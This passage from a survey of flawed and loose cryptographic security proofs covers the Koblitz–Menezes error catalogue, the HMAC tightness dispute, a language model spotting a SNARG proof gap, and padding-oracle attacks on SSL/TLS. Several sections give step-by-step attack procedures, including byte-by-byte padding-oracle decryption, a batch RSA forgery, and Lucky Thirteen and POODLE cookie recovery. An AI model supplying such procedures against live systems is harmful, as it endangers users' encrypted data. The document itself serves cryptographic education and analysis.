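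Another relative, XOCB, was broken within days of its presentation at Eurocrypt 2023. *Padding-based forgeries in the mode XOCB* (Liénardy, 2023) showed that its message padding allows trivial forgeries, found the corresponding error in the proof, and proposed a simple fix borrowed from OCB3.

### A weaker bound, a missing check and a withdrawn scheme

Koblitz and Menezes distinguish four outcomes when a proof is found to contain an error. Somebody may repair the proof, perhaps with a small change to the scheme, or prove a weaker result. Failing that, there may still be a convincing informal argument that the scheme resists the same attacks. In the worst case, a realistic attack shows that the theorem was false. They advise assuming the worst until somebody establishes which outcome applies.

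In 2004 David McGrew and John Viega published a security proof for GCM, a very widely used mode of authenticated encryption. In 2012 Tetsu Iwata, Keisuke Ohashi and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that one of the proof's lemmas, about collisions between counter values, was false. They proved weaker bounds, which allow the attacker a higher chance of success, and GCM stayed in use.

The error in HMQV's proof affected the protocol itself. HMQV lets two parties agree on a secret key. Hugo Krawczyk designed it in 2005 as a faster variant of an older protocol, MQV, and gave a proof of its security. In MQV, each party checks that the other's public key is valid. Krawczyk left this check out to save time, because his proof did not seem to need it. But MQV's designers had added the check to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof was flawed, and the same attack worked against some versions of HMQV. Alfred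 Menezes, who published the criticism in 2007, helped design MQV and so had a stake in the comparison. Koblitz and Menezes conclude that designers should be cautious about omitting a validation step.

Thomas Ristenpart and Rogaway proposed XLS in 2007 as a way to extend a cipher that handles only whole blocks to messages of other lengths. They claimed to have proved that an attacker with access to both encryption and decryption could not tell the result from a random permutation. In 2014 Mridul Nandi disproved this with an attack that needs only three queries, and the designers withdrew the scheme.

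### The catalogue of flawed proofs

All three cases are in a table of ten major flawed proofs that Koblitz and Menezes compiled, each for a scheme that has had some practical importance:

| Scheme | Proof published | Error published |
|---|---|---|
| OAEP | 1994 | 2002 (first circulated in 2000) |
| Signature schemes | 2002 | 2012 |
| Identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 |
| GCM | 2004 | 2012 |
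| HMQV | 2005 | 2007 |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC | 2005 and 2006 | 2016 |
| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 |
| XLS | 2007 | 2014 |
| Tweakable encryption | 2007 | 2015 |
| Ideal cipher built from a random oracle | 2008 | 2011 |

Seven of the ten proofs appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences. The errors went unnoticed for two to eleven years. In their triple encryption paper, Bellare and Rogaway warned that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable". Three years later, Peter Gaži and Ueli Maurer found an error in that paper's proof.

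A longer list adds 35 protocols or types of protocol, and another list covers errors found by Nandi and his co-authors. One item is direct anonymous attestation, which lets a security chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Researchers found flaws in several of its proofs, and manufacturers had sold over 500 million of the chips.

One method for checking many RSA signatures at once multiplies the signatures together, raises the product to the public exponent e, and compares the result with the product of the message hashes. Its security proof assumed that all the messages were different, but the definition of security did not require this. Suppose e = 3 and an attacker wants the check to accept an unsigned message M′. The attacker multiplies one genuine signature in the batch by the hash of M′, then adds three copies of M′ to the batch, each with 1 as its signature. This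 multiplies both sides of the comparison by the cube of the hash, so the batch passes.

These lists do not show how often security proofs are wrong. Two critics of the field collected the examples because the proofs had failed, and nobody has checked a random sample. In 2018, researchers posted 1,251 papers to the field's main preprint archive. Calculating an error rate would mean finding out how many of those papers contained proofs and how many of the proofs were wrong, including errors no one has found.

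Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish. Academics need many publications, and most appear at conferences with strict deadlines, so authors and reviewers both work in a hurry. Proofs usually go into an appendix that reviewers are not expected to read. Journals struggle to find referees for long proofs because the credit goes to authors, not reviewers.

This seems a plausible account of how errors get into print, although they don't test it by comparing cryptography with other fields. It explains less well why errors last. The OCB2 error survived for 14 years even though other researchers published many papers on the OCB family, including attacks that matched the proven bounds, attacks that exploited misuse, and improvements to the theorems. Most people took the existing proof as settled. Minematsu and Inoue think active checking by third parties matters even more than the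 quality of proofs.

### An error found by a language model

In 2025 Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted *SNARGs for NP from LWE*, and a language model found an error in the proof within days. A SNARG, or succinct non-interactive argument, is a short message that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and takes far less time to check than the statement itself. NP is the class of statements for which a proposed solution is easy to check. LWE, or learning with errors, is the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors, and much of lattice-based cryptography relies on it being hard.

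Earlier SNARGs for NP needed random oracles, less trusted assumptions, or very complex and inefficient techniques. Guan and Yogev claimed to build one from only a strong form of the LWE assumption, which says that even certain very long computations cannot solve LWE. Other cryptographers celebrated the result.

Their construction starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, a long proof that a verifier can check by reading only a few positions. It uses random values to compute a short digest of this proof, called a shadow. The paper's definition required perfect consistency, which means that two valid proofs that agree at the positions read must have the same shadow for every choice of the random values. The construction achieved this only with high probability, so the shadows could differ for rare choices. The security argument relied on perfect consistency in assuming that opening a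 commitment fixes a unique shadow, but an attacker could search for these rare choices and use them to argue for a false statement.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how an internal Google model found the mismatch. The researchers prompted the model to review the paper, criticize its own review for mistakes and invented claims, revise it, and criticize the revision before writing a final version. Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, independently confirmed that the flaw was fatal to the main theorem. Guan and Yogev agreed and added a note to their paper saying that its proof had a gap.

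Guan and Yogev did not know how to fix the flaw in the proof in *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, according to *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a blog post by zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software. They later removed the claim about LWE but kept other parts of the paper. The revised version instead has a conditional theorem for languages that have a suitable proof with shadows.

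The evidence for the error is strong, since Guan and Yogev are co-authors of Google's account. The account is much weaker evidence of how well such reviews work in general, because Google chose to publish a success, and Jain and Jin noted that the model had also raised less relevant issues. zkSecurity, which sells its own AI auditing tool, points out that Google did not report whether any of the other objections were false, and asks how the method would perform on a large sample of papers.

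## Valid proofs whose numerical guarantee is empty

The bound for 1024-bit RSA-OAEP is one of several correct theorems that guarantee little or nothing at the sizes people use.

### Full Domain Hash in numbers

In Bellare and Rogaway's proof for Full Domain Hash signatures, the solver gives its target y as the answer to only one hash query, so its success probability is lower than the forger's by a factor of about the number of hash queries the forger makes.

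Cryptographers believe that breaking 2048-bit RSA takes about 2¹¹² operations. If the forger computes 2⁶⁰ hashes, the usual calculation divides 2¹¹² by 2⁶⁰, so the theorem guarantees only that a forgery takes about 2⁵² operations. This slightly understates the guarantee, because nobody can make 2⁶⁰ queries in 2⁵² steps. A forger that spends all its time on hash queries needs at least 2⁵⁶ steps, which is still far too few. For the original theorem to guarantee 2¹¹² operations against 2⁶⁰ hash queries, inverting RSA would have to take 2¹⁷² operations, which requires a modulus more than twice as long.

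Coron's reduction for the RSA version plants the target y in many hash values. For each message, the solver picks a random s. With probability 1 − 1/q_s, where q_s is the number of signatures the forger requests, it returns s^e mod N as the hash and can later sign the message with s. Otherwise it returns y·s^e mod N. It cannot sign that message, but dividing a forged signature on it by s gives the e-th root of y mod N. The solver can answer all q_s signature requests with probability about 0.37, and the forgery is then on a message whose hash contains y with probability 1/q_s. The guarantee therefore no longer depends on the number of hash queries. If Alice signs 2³⁰ messages, about a billion, it is about 2⁸² operations, ignoring a factor of 2.7.

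Alice's signatures are the same under both theorems, so the difference between 2⁵² and 2⁸² comes entirely from the proofs. No known method of forging the signatures is faster than inverting RSA. Koblitz and Menezes still argue against dismissing a large gap as minor until someone finds a tight reduction or otherwise rules out an attack that exploits the gap.

### Blum-Blum-Shub and QUAD

An asymptotic theorem can hide the loss completely. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a secret number modulo n and outputting the lowest bits of each result. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring n. It runs faster if it outputs more bits per squaring, and there is a theorem that O(log log n) bits are safe. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Some writers took the factor to be 1 and concluded that a 768-bit modulus, for which log₂ log₂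 n is about 9.6, allows 9 bits per squaring.

Koblitz and Menezes checked this advice against the two best concrete theorems. One covers only attackers whose running time is below a huge negative number. The other covers only those whose running time is below 2 raised to a large negative power, far less than a single operation. No such attackers exist, so neither theorem guarantees any security at this size. A time limit can be negative because it is the time needed for factoring minus the time the solver spends on its own work.

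QUAD is a stream cipher, which stretches a short key into a long string of bits that the sender adds to the message. Its security proof relies on the hardness of MQ, the problem of solving systems of quadratic equations over a finite field. MQ is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every instance would also solve a huge class of other problems thought to be intractable, but this doesn't show how hard MQ is at a particular size. The proof's reduction was also loose. The designers gave timings for three parameter sets when they presented QUAD at Eurocrypt 2006. Yang and colleagues broke the cipher for one set, solved the underlying MQ problem for another, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing for the third.

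### The advice string in the HMAC proof

HMAC is a MAC built from a hash function, and internet protocols such as TLS and SSH use it. Security proofs are usually about NMAC, a close relative, and carry over to HMAC under some extra assumptions. Hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 process a message in 512-bit blocks. A compression function f takes the current c-bit state and the next block and returns a new state, where c is 128 for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1. NMAC starts the hash from a secret key instead of the usual public state, then hashes the result again under a second secret key.

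The original security argument assumed that collisions, pairs of messages with the same hash, are hard to find even when the starting state is secret. Attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 showed that this was false for both functions, although nobody could break HMAC itself. In 2006 Bellare, in *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC*, replaced this assumption with one about f alone: f is a pseudorandom function, so nobody without the key can tell its outputs from those of a random function. He proved that an attacker who makes q queries of at most m blocks each can distinguish NMAC from a random function with advantage at most

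A₁ + (q(q − 1)/2)·(2m·A₂ + 1/2^c).

Here A₁ and A₂ are the advantages of two attackers on f that the proof constructs.

The second of these depends on finding two messages that collide in the inner hash. One way is to run the attacker on NMAC and pick two of its queries, but this takes as long as the attacker does. Bellare avoided this running time with a technique called coin-fixing. The pairs that the attacker produces collide with some average probability, so at least one pair must collide with at least that probability. An algorithm with this pair written into its code does not need to run the attacker and finishes in about m steps.

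Bellare then estimated what the theorem guarantees in practice. If the best attack on f is to guess keys, an algorithm that runs for t steps has an advantage of about t/2^c, so A₂ is about m/2^c. The whole bound is then roughly m²q²/2^c, which reaches 1 at q = 2^(c/2)/m queries. For messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, that is 2⁴⁴ queries with MD5 and 2⁶⁰ with SHA-1.

Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at HMAC*, objected to this estimate. The pair of messages exists, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it. Complexity theorists call information built into an algorithm in this way an advice string, and they call an algorithm that uses one non-uniform. Because Bellare's proof turns an attack on NMAC into a non-uniform attack on f, it guarantees NMAC's security only if f resists non-uniform attacks, some of which are more effective than guessing keys.

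In a simple example, y₀ is the block for which the fifth output bit of f is 1 under the largest share of keys. Chance variation among 2^c keys makes this share differ from one half by about 2^(−c/2). An attacker who knows y₀ can query it once, check the fifth bit, and gain an advantage of about that size. For MD5 this is 2⁻⁶⁴, while one guess at the key gives about 2⁻¹²⁸. Finding y₀ would take far more work than guessing the key, but the model excludes this work. With 2^(−c/2) in place of A₂, the bound reaches 1 at 2^(c/4)/√m queries, or 2²² for MD5 and 2³⁰ for SHA-1. Koblitz and Menezes considered even these figures optimistic, since better non-uniform attacks might exist for a particular hash function.

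### Replies and better bounds

Bernstein's slides *The HMAC brawl* (2012) cover the first weeks of the dispute. Koblitz and Menezes first wrote of a "fundamental flaw" in the proof. Bellare objected to the word, and they changed it to "defect". Yehuda Lindell insisted that there was no flaw, because the proof is correct in the non-uniform model. Bellare told Koblitz by email that concrete security is inherently non-uniform and that he had expected his readers to know this.

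The theorem was correct, but it was about non-uniform attacks, and Bellare's estimate combined it with the cost of the best ordinary attack. Koblitz and Menezes were right that the resulting numbers did not follow. Bernstein traced the problem to the standard measure of a cipher's security, which takes the maximum advantage over all algorithms with a given running time and ignores the time needed to find the algorithm. In 2005 Bellare and Rogaway had suggested that, for AES with a 128-bit key, this maximum might be only a small multiple of (t + q)/2¹²⁸. Non-uniform attacks contradict that conjecture too, because they reach an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁴ in constant time.

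Theorists often call a non-uniform proof stronger than a uniform one because it rules out more attackers. Koblitz and Menezes reply that it also assumes more, since the underlying problem must resist those same attackers. So neither kind of theorem implies the other. The non-uniform assumption is also hard to test, because cryptanalysts can only try algorithms they can find.

In the full version of April 2014, Bellare accepted that his earlier conjectures had been over-optimistic. He stated separately what the theorem gives without coin-fixing. In that case the solver runs the attacker, so A₂ grows with the attacker's running time t and the bound becomes about mq²t/2^c. Taking t to be about q, he calculated that the bound holds up to 2^(c/3)/m^(1/3) queries. He wrote that it was not clear to him what to assume about f when the proof does use coin-fixing.

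By then, *A Closer Look at HMAC* (Pietrzak, 2013) and *The Exact PRF-Security of NMAC and HMAC* (Gaži, Pietrzak and Rybár, 2014) had given better proofs, which use no advice strings and show that an attacker's advantage against NMAC is at most about mq times the best advantage against f. If key guessing is the best feasible attack on f, and the solver's own running time is neglected as in Bellare's estimate, this bound reaches 1 at 2^(c/2)/√m queries. The best known attack on NMAC, a general search for collisions, needs the same number of queries.

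For messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, the four estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Queries covered | With MD5 | With SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare, 2006 | 2^(c/2)/m | 2⁴⁴ | 2⁶⁰ |
| Koblitz and Menezes, correcting it | 2^(c/4)/√m | 2²² | 2³⁰ |
| Bellare, 2014, no coin-fixing | 2^(c/3)/m^(1/3) | 2³⁶ | 2⁴⁷ |
| From the bound of Gaži and colleagues | 2^(c/2)/√m | 2⁵⁴ | 2⁷⁰ |

Gaži and colleagues also constructed a pseudorandom function f for which an attack on NMAC achieves nearly the full loss of mq, so no proof that assumes only that f is pseudorandom can give a much smaller loss. The attack does not apply to MD5 or SHA-1, but it refuted a bound with a loss of only m that Koblitz and Menezes had claimed in a preliminary version of their work.

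Koblitz and Menezes (2014), in *Response to Crypto 2014 Paper by Gaži, Pietrzak, and Rybár*, acknowledged the error but pointed out that their published version had already corrected it by using a stronger assumption. They had also proved a bound with a loss of mq before Gaži and colleagues did. They objected to calling such a bound "tight" because, although optimal, it loses a factor of mq, which they thought too large for a meaningful guarantee. Whether the factor is too large depends on f. If no feasible attack on f does better than guessing its key, the bound still covers 2⁵⁴ queries with MD5, but the bound multiplies any weakness in f by mq.

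Koblitz and Menezes were equally sceptical about a result of their own. In *Another Look at Security Theorems for 1-Key Nested MACs* (2013), they proved a theorem without advice strings for a class of schemes that includes HMAC, then explained why the theorem was of doubtful value for judging the security of those schemes in practice.

Researchers also disagree about how common the original mistake was. Gaži and colleagues say that numerous papers made such over-optimistic estimates. Koblitz and Menezes found three other cases in a literature search, two of which adopted Bellare's method or result. They later discussed another case, the proof for a hash-based signature scheme called WOTS-PRF. That proof loses a factor of κ⁶³ at typical settings, where κ is the largest number of keys under which a function maps one particular input to the same output. The designers argued that κ is at most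 2, because otherwise an attacker who knew a suitable input and output could tell the function from a random one. But nobody knows how to find such a pair efficiently. For a random function with 256-bit values, κ is expected to be about 98, so the loss is about 2⁴¹⁶ instead of 2⁶³.

### When an attack uses the gap

Some tightness gaps correspond to real attacks. The clearest cases come from proofs that consider a single user, when an attacker in practice may be satisfied with breaking into any one of n accounts. To extend a proof for a single-user MAC to n users, the solver assigns the key under attack to a random user and generates the other n − 1 keys itself. This works only if the attacker chooses that user, which happens one time in n, so the tightness gap is n.

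An attacker can exploit this entire gap by collecting every user's tag on the same message, then guessing keys and comparing each result with all n tags at once. With 128-bit keys and 2³⁰ users, the attacker finds one user's key after about 2⁹⁸ guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. Koblitz and Menezes report attacks that gain the same factor of n on several encryption schemes with single-user proofs, including OCB. Making 2⁹⁸ guesses is still infeasible, but Koblitz and Menezes also found a practical multi-user attack on the version of HMAC standardized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Cryptographers have since proved bounds for GCM and other schemes that hardly depend on the number of users.

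MQDSS is a signature scheme based on the MQ problem. Its designers gave an asymptotic reduction and acknowledged that it did not support any specific choice of parameters. They chose the parameters by estimating how many operations the fastest known attacks on MQ would take, and submitted one set to NIST's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography with a claimed security of 2¹²⁸ operations. In August 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2⁹⁵ operations. Their attack still takes exponential time, so it does not contradict the theorem. It shows that the difficulty of solving MQ was the wrong measure of the difficulty of forging a signature, which the loose reduction could not rule out.

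A tightness gap can also make a system look less secure than it is. If all users of an elliptic-curve system share one curve, there is a tight proof that recovering any one of the users' private keys is as hard as recovering a particular user's key. If each user has a different curve, no such proof is known. Taken literally, this favours the shared curve, but Koblitz and Menezes think it defies common sense that sharing a curve would make keys safer.

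Loose proofs can still rule out structural flaws, and this is their usual defence. The theorem for Full Domain Hash excludes attacks below 2⁵² operations, and so excludes anything like the forgery against OCB2, which needs almost no computation. The successful attacks on multi-user MACs and MQDSS needed far more computation than a structural break but far less than the advertised security level, and a loose theorem does not exclude attacks in that range. The defence is weaker still for a purely asymptotic theorem, which excludes nothing at any particular size.

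### How lattice standards choose their sizes

Many of the new quantum-resistant schemes rely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations. A theorem by Oded Regev relates random instances of LWE to the hardest instances of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The lattice problem is to find a basis, a set of vectors that generates the grid, whose longest vector is at most γ times the shortest possible length. Supporters present this link to the hardest instances as a special advantage of lattice schemes. Chris Peikert, a leading researcher in the field, described such reductions as "a hard-and-fast guarantee".

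Koblitz and Menezes describe a calculation for one reasonable set of parameters, in which the theorem turns an algorithm that solves random LWE instances in time T into a quantum algorithm that solves the hardest lattice instances in time 2⁵⁰⁴·T. At those parameters, the theorem gives a useful lower bound on the difficulty of LWE only if the lattice problem takes more than 2⁵⁰⁴ operations. Few researchers have studied the problem at the relevant values of γ, though it is known to be NP-hard for much smaller values and easy for much larger ones. The reductions from attacks on the actual schemes to LWE introduce further losses.

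In 2024 NIST published its main lattice standards, ML-KEM for establishing shared keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Their designers chose parameters to meet the target security levels by estimating how much computation the best known lattice attacks would need at each size, rather than deriving key sizes from a theorem like Regev's. The reductions support the choice of problem and the way the schemes are built around it, but confidence in the parameters comes from cryptanalysis. A faster lattice algorithm could therefore make the current parameters too small without contradicting any of the proofs.

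## Padding oracle attacks on SSL and TLS

TLS and its predecessor SSL suffered a series of padding oracle attacks from 2002 onwards. The security proofs for their encryption were correct, and the attacks did not rely on loose bounds. Attackers learned secrets from how a receiver reacted to a badly formatted message. Koblitz and Menezes describe a cycle in which cryptographers prove a result about a simplified TLS, someone exploits a detail the model left out, and both the protocol and the model change before the next attack.

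### How CBC encrypts and pads

A block cipher E encrypts only whole blocks, which are 16 bytes long in AES. In CBC, short for cipher block chaining, the sender combines each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

C[i] = E(C[i−1] ⊕ M[i]).

For the first message block, an extra block called the initialization vector (IV) serves as C[0]. The receiver applies D, the inverse of E, and computes

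M[i] = D(C[i]) ⊕ C[i−1].

Anyone who can alter the traffic can make controlled changes to the plaintext. If an attacker XORs a byte of ciphertext block C[i−1] with some value, the same byte of plaintext block M[i] is XORed with that value, while M[i−1] turns into gibberish.

Few messages fill their last block exactly, so the sender adds padding. In a common scheme, each of the n padding bytes has the value n, so valid padding in hexadecimal is 01, 02 02, 03 03 03, and so on. After decryption, the receiver reads the last byte, checks that the padding has the right form, and removes it. TLS uses the same scheme with every value lower by one, starting from 00, and allows the padding to run over several blocks.

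### Vaudenay's attack on one byte

A padding oracle is any behaviour of a receiver that reveals whether a decrypted message had valid padding. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that an attacker can decrypt messages without the key by repeatedly obtaining this one bit of information.

Suppose that an attacker has captured a ciphertext block Y whose plaintext ends in the letter K, which is 4B in hexadecimal. The ciphertext block before Y ends in A7. The last byte of D(Y) is then 4B ⊕ A7 = EC. The attacker can see A7 but does not know 4B or EC, and proceeds as follows:

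1. Make up a random block R and send R followed by Y. The receiver decrypts Y to D(Y) ⊕ R.
2. Try the values 00, 01, 02 and so on as the last byte of R. Nearly all of them produce invalid padding. When the byte is ED, the decrypted block ends in EC ⊕ ED = 01, and the receiver accepts the padding.
3. Compute ED ⊕ 01 = EC, the last byte of D(Y).
4. Compute EC ⊕ A7 = 4B, which is the letter K.

Occasionally the receiver accepts because the block ends in 02 02 or a longer valid pattern. The attacker can detect this by changing the second-to-last byte of R and sending the message again, since only one-byte padding is certain to remain valid.

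To find the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of R to EC ⊕ 02 = EE, so that the decrypted block ends in 02. The attacker then varies the second-to-last byte of R until the receiver sees 02 02. Each byte takes 128 tries on average, so an 8-byte block takes about 1,024 tries and a 16-byte AES block about 2,048. Guessing an AES block outright could take 2¹²⁸ tries.

In 2002, the attack's success depended on how each protocol handled errors. WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones, reported padding errors unencrypted and seldom ended the session, so it was an ideal oracle. TLS 1.0 ended the session at the first padding error, so an attacker had only one guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of finding the last byte of a block.

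Vaudenay also applied the attack to HCBC, a variant of CBC that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure against chosen-plaintext attacks. HCBC applies a secret hash function H to the previous ciphertext block before the XOR. One natural choice is H(x) = K₁·x, with multiplication in a finite field and K₁ as part of the secret key. If the receiver accepts the padding for two different blocks R and R′ sent before the same Y, then H(R) ⊕ D(Y) and H(R′) ⊕ D(Y) probably both end in 01. If so, K₁·(R ⊕ R′) ends in 00, and several such pairs are enough to determine K₁. The oracle thus reveals part of the key, which it does not do for ordinary CBC. The theorem for HCBC still holds, because its model gives the attacker no padding oracle.

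Vaudenay first thought a MAC would be an excessive remedy and considered encrypting an unkeyed hash along with the padded message. David Wagner found an attack on this scheme for messages that begin with a secret and continue with text the attacker controls. The attacker guesses the secret, computes the hash for a shorter message containing the guess, and has the sender include this hash in the text. The attacker then truncates the ciphertext just after the hash, and the receiver accepts the shortened message only if the guess was right.

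### Krawczyk's theorem and its conditions

TLS used a MAC, but it didn't protect the padding. The sender computed the MAC of the message, then appended the padding and encrypted everything, so the receiver had to decrypt and remove the padding before it could find the MAC. SSH version 2 computed its MAC over the padded message. This stopped the attack because a receiver could check the MAC before removing the padding.

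Krawczyk (2001) had studied this question of order in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*. Encrypting first and then computing a MAC of the ciphertext, as IPsec does, is safe with any secure cipher and any secure MAC. He showed that the SSL order has no such general guarantee by designing a cipher that makes it fail. The cipher encodes each 0 of the plaintext and MAC as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then XORs the result with a random-looking string.

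An attacker flips both bits of one encoded pair in the ciphertext. If the original bit was 1, the flip turns 01 into 10 or 10 into 01, both of which encode 1, so the message and its MAC are unchanged and the receiver accepts. If the original bit was 0, the flip turns 00 into 11, which is not a valid code, and the receiver rejects. Each reaction reveals one bit of the message, even though the cipher on its own gives perfect secrecy and the MAC is unbreakable.

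Under his theorem about CBC, by contrast, an attacker who can obtain encryptions of messages of its choice has only a small chance of producing any new ciphertext that the receiver will accept. The theorem requires messages that fill whole blocks, a MAC tag exactly one block long, a fresh random IV for each message, and no padding. TLS did not meet these conditions. With AES and the usual MAC, for instance, its blocks were 128 bits long and its tags were 160 bits long.

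In Krawczyk's model, the receiver rejects an altered ciphertext for only one reason, a wrong MAC. The attacker can predict the rejection, so learns nothing from it. Padding adds a second reason for rejection, and which of the two applies depends on the secret plaintext.

Krawczyk came close to seeing this. His counterexample used an encoding between the MAC and the encryption, and he noted that people often use such encodings for padding. He also warned that a seemingly harmless change could break security. But the theorem did not support the assurance he gave to users of existing software.

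### Intercepting a password

TLS encrypted its error messages, so an eavesdropper could not tell a padding error from a MAC error, and it ended the session after either one. These two obstacles protected it from Vaudenay's original attack, but *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, 2003) overcame both.

When the padding was wrong, OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, skipped the MAC check and sent its error message slightly sooner, so the timing showed which check had failed. To get more than one guess, the attacker used many sessions in which an email program sent the same password in the same position. Canvel and colleagues estimated that an attacker not too far from the server could intercept an email account's password in less than an hour.

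On 19 February 2003, OpenSSL released a countermeasure that computes a MAC even when the padding is wrong. TLS 1.1 adopted this approach in 2006. Bad padding leaves no way to know where the message ends, so the standard recommended checking the MAC as if there were no padding. It acknowledged a small remaining timing difference, "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable", and TLS 1.2 repeated the passage in 2008. Böck later commented that TLS 1.2 tells implementers to fix the timing, proposes a method, and then says the method doesn't really fix it.

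TLS 1.1 also changed the IVs. Krawczyk's model simplified them by using a new random IV for each message, but TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of one message as the IV for the next. An attacker who can make the victim encrypt chosen data can use this to test a guess G for an earlier block M[i]. The attacker submits G ⊕ C[i−1] ⊕ IV as the next block. The sender XORs this with the IV, which cancels out, and encrypts G ⊕ C[i−1]. The result equals C[i] exactly when the guess is right. OpenSSL's account of the problem includes an email about it from February 2002. In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo turned it into a practical attack on web browsers, called BEAST.

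### A proof that included the padding

Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, in *Tag Size Does Matter* (2011), proved the first theorem about CBC encryption in TLS that covered the padding TLS actually uses. They also addressed the use of padding to hide a message's length, which earlier definitions ignored. TLS lets senders add extra padding for this purpose because message lengths can reveal which web pages someone visits or what they say in an internet phone call.

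Their security notion, length-hiding authenticated encryption, is defined by a game in which the attacker submits two messages, possibly of different lengths, and chooses the length of the ciphertext. The attacker receives an encryption of one of the messages and has to guess which. It may also submit other ciphertexts for decryption. According to their theorem, TLS encryption is secure in this sense if the message, its tag and one byte of padding together are too long for a single block.

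A simple attack works if the message and tag fit in a single block. Suppose the cipher is AES, the tag has 10 bytes, and a sender encrypts either "NO" or "YES" with enough padding to fill two blocks. For "NO", the first block contains 2 bytes of message, 10 of tag and 4 of padding, and the second block is all padding. Each of the 20 padding bytes has the value 0x13. The attacker drops the second ciphertext block and XORs each of the last four bytes of the IV with 0x10, which changes the four remaining padding bytes to 0x03. This is valid padding, so the receiver accepts the message.

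For "YES", the first block has only 3 bytes of padding. The same change gives those bytes valid values but also alters the last byte of the tag, so the receiver rejects the message. TLS 1.2 used tags of at least 160 bits, which are longer than a block, but a standardized extension allowed 80-bit tags. Paterson and his co-authors knew of no vulnerable software at the time.

Their theorem also required uniform error reporting, meaning that the receiver's behaviour must not reveal why it rejected a ciphertext. Paterson and colleagues stated that this applied to timing as well as error messages. According to bristolcrypto's *A long answer to the simple question, "Is TLS provably secure?"* (2012), Shrimpton answered yes in a talk, with caveats that included using the right model and well-chosen parameters.

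### Lucky Thirteen

The small timing difference that the TLS standards had dismissed was large enough to violate this condition. In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson used this difference to recover plaintext from implementations that followed the standards' advice.

The difference comes from how HMAC processes data. Its hash function works on 64-byte blocks and adds at least 9 bytes of its own, so input of up to 55 bytes fits in one block and 56 bytes need two. To compute the full HMAC, the receiver performs four hash steps in the first case and five in the second. One step takes less than a microsecond on a modern processor.

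TLS computes the MAC over the message and 13 bytes of header data. An attacker sends four ciphertext blocks, 64 bytes in all, and arranges for the last one to decrypt to the target plaintext block XORed with a mask of the attacker's choice. With AES and a 20-byte tag, there are three possibilities:

| End of the last decrypted block | Padding removed | Data under the MAC | Hash steps |
|---|---|---|---|
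| 00 | 1 byte | 56 bytes | 5 |
| 01 01 or longer valid padding | 2 bytes or more | 55 bytes or fewer | 4 |
| Anything else | none | 57 bytes | 5 |

The MAC check fails in every case, but the error message arrives slightly sooner when the block ends in 01 01 or longer valid padding. The attacker tries up to 2¹⁶ masks for the last two bytes until the faster response appears, then recovers the other 14 bytes as in Vaudenay's attack, with at most 256 masks for each. If the header data had been 12 bytes long, one byte of valid padding would also have produced the faster response, making the attack easier.

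Every wrong guess ends a TLS session, and random network delays hide a difference this small unless the attacker repeats each measurement many times. In the basic attack against OpenSSL, an attacker on the victim's local network needed about 2²³ sessions, or eight million, to recover one block. AlFardan and Paterson conceded that this seemed only a theoretical threat. But they estimated that about 2¹³ sessions per byte would be enough if malicious code in the victim's browser opened the sessions and controlled the position of a login cookie. They also attacked DTLS, a version of TLS that tolerates errors within a session. They could send several copies of a ciphertext to add up the timing differences, which made the attack practical even from a distance.

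Pironti and colleagues independently found essentially the same timing difference but thought it was too small to measure over a network. AlFardan and Paterson found every implementation they examined vulnerable to their attacks, variants of them, or, in one case, an older attack.

Paterson co-authored both the proof and the attack. He and AlFardan wrote that the attacks do not contradict the theorem but "relativize" its applicability to practice. Koblitz and Menezes said more bluntly that the 2011 results don't apply to practice. This is fair to the implementations of 2013, which did not meet the theorem's condition. But the condition was explicit, unlike the assumptions behind Krawczyk's public assurance, and it identified the property that implementers had to check. The condition was hard to meet because programmers had to achieve the equal processing times that the theorem assumed, using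 code that parses padding of unknown length.

ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) attributed the problem to the order of operations and argued that authentication should always come after encryption. Paterson and his co-authors had recommended either the same change or a dedicated authenticated encryption scheme. A TLS extension later allowed CBC connections to encrypt before authenticating. Replacing the old design took time because only TLS 1.2 supported dedicated schemes, and in January 2013 only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported TLS 1.2.

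### POODLE and the unspecified bytes

Uniform error reporting does not help against POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0 that Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz published in 2014. In SSL 3.0, the last padding byte gives the length of the padding. The other padding bytes can have any value, and the MAC does not cover them. The 2011 theorem was about the TLS format, which specifies every padding byte.

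With 16-byte blocks, the attacker adjusts the length of a request so that the last block contains only padding. Its last byte is then 15 (0F in hexadecimal), and the receiver ignores the other bytes. The attacker replaces this block with a ciphertext block C[i] that contains part of a login cookie. The receiver decrypts it to D(C[i]) ⊕ C[m−1], where C[m−1] is the ciphertext block before the replaced one. If the last byte of the result is 0F, the receiver discards the whole block, finds the original message and MAC intact, and accepts the message. This happens about once in 256 attempts.

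The attacker then knows that the last byte of D(C[i]) is 0F XORed with the last byte of C[m−1]. XORing this with the last byte of C[i−1] gives a byte of the cookie. To get the next byte, the attacker has the browser send the request again with the cookie shifted by one position.

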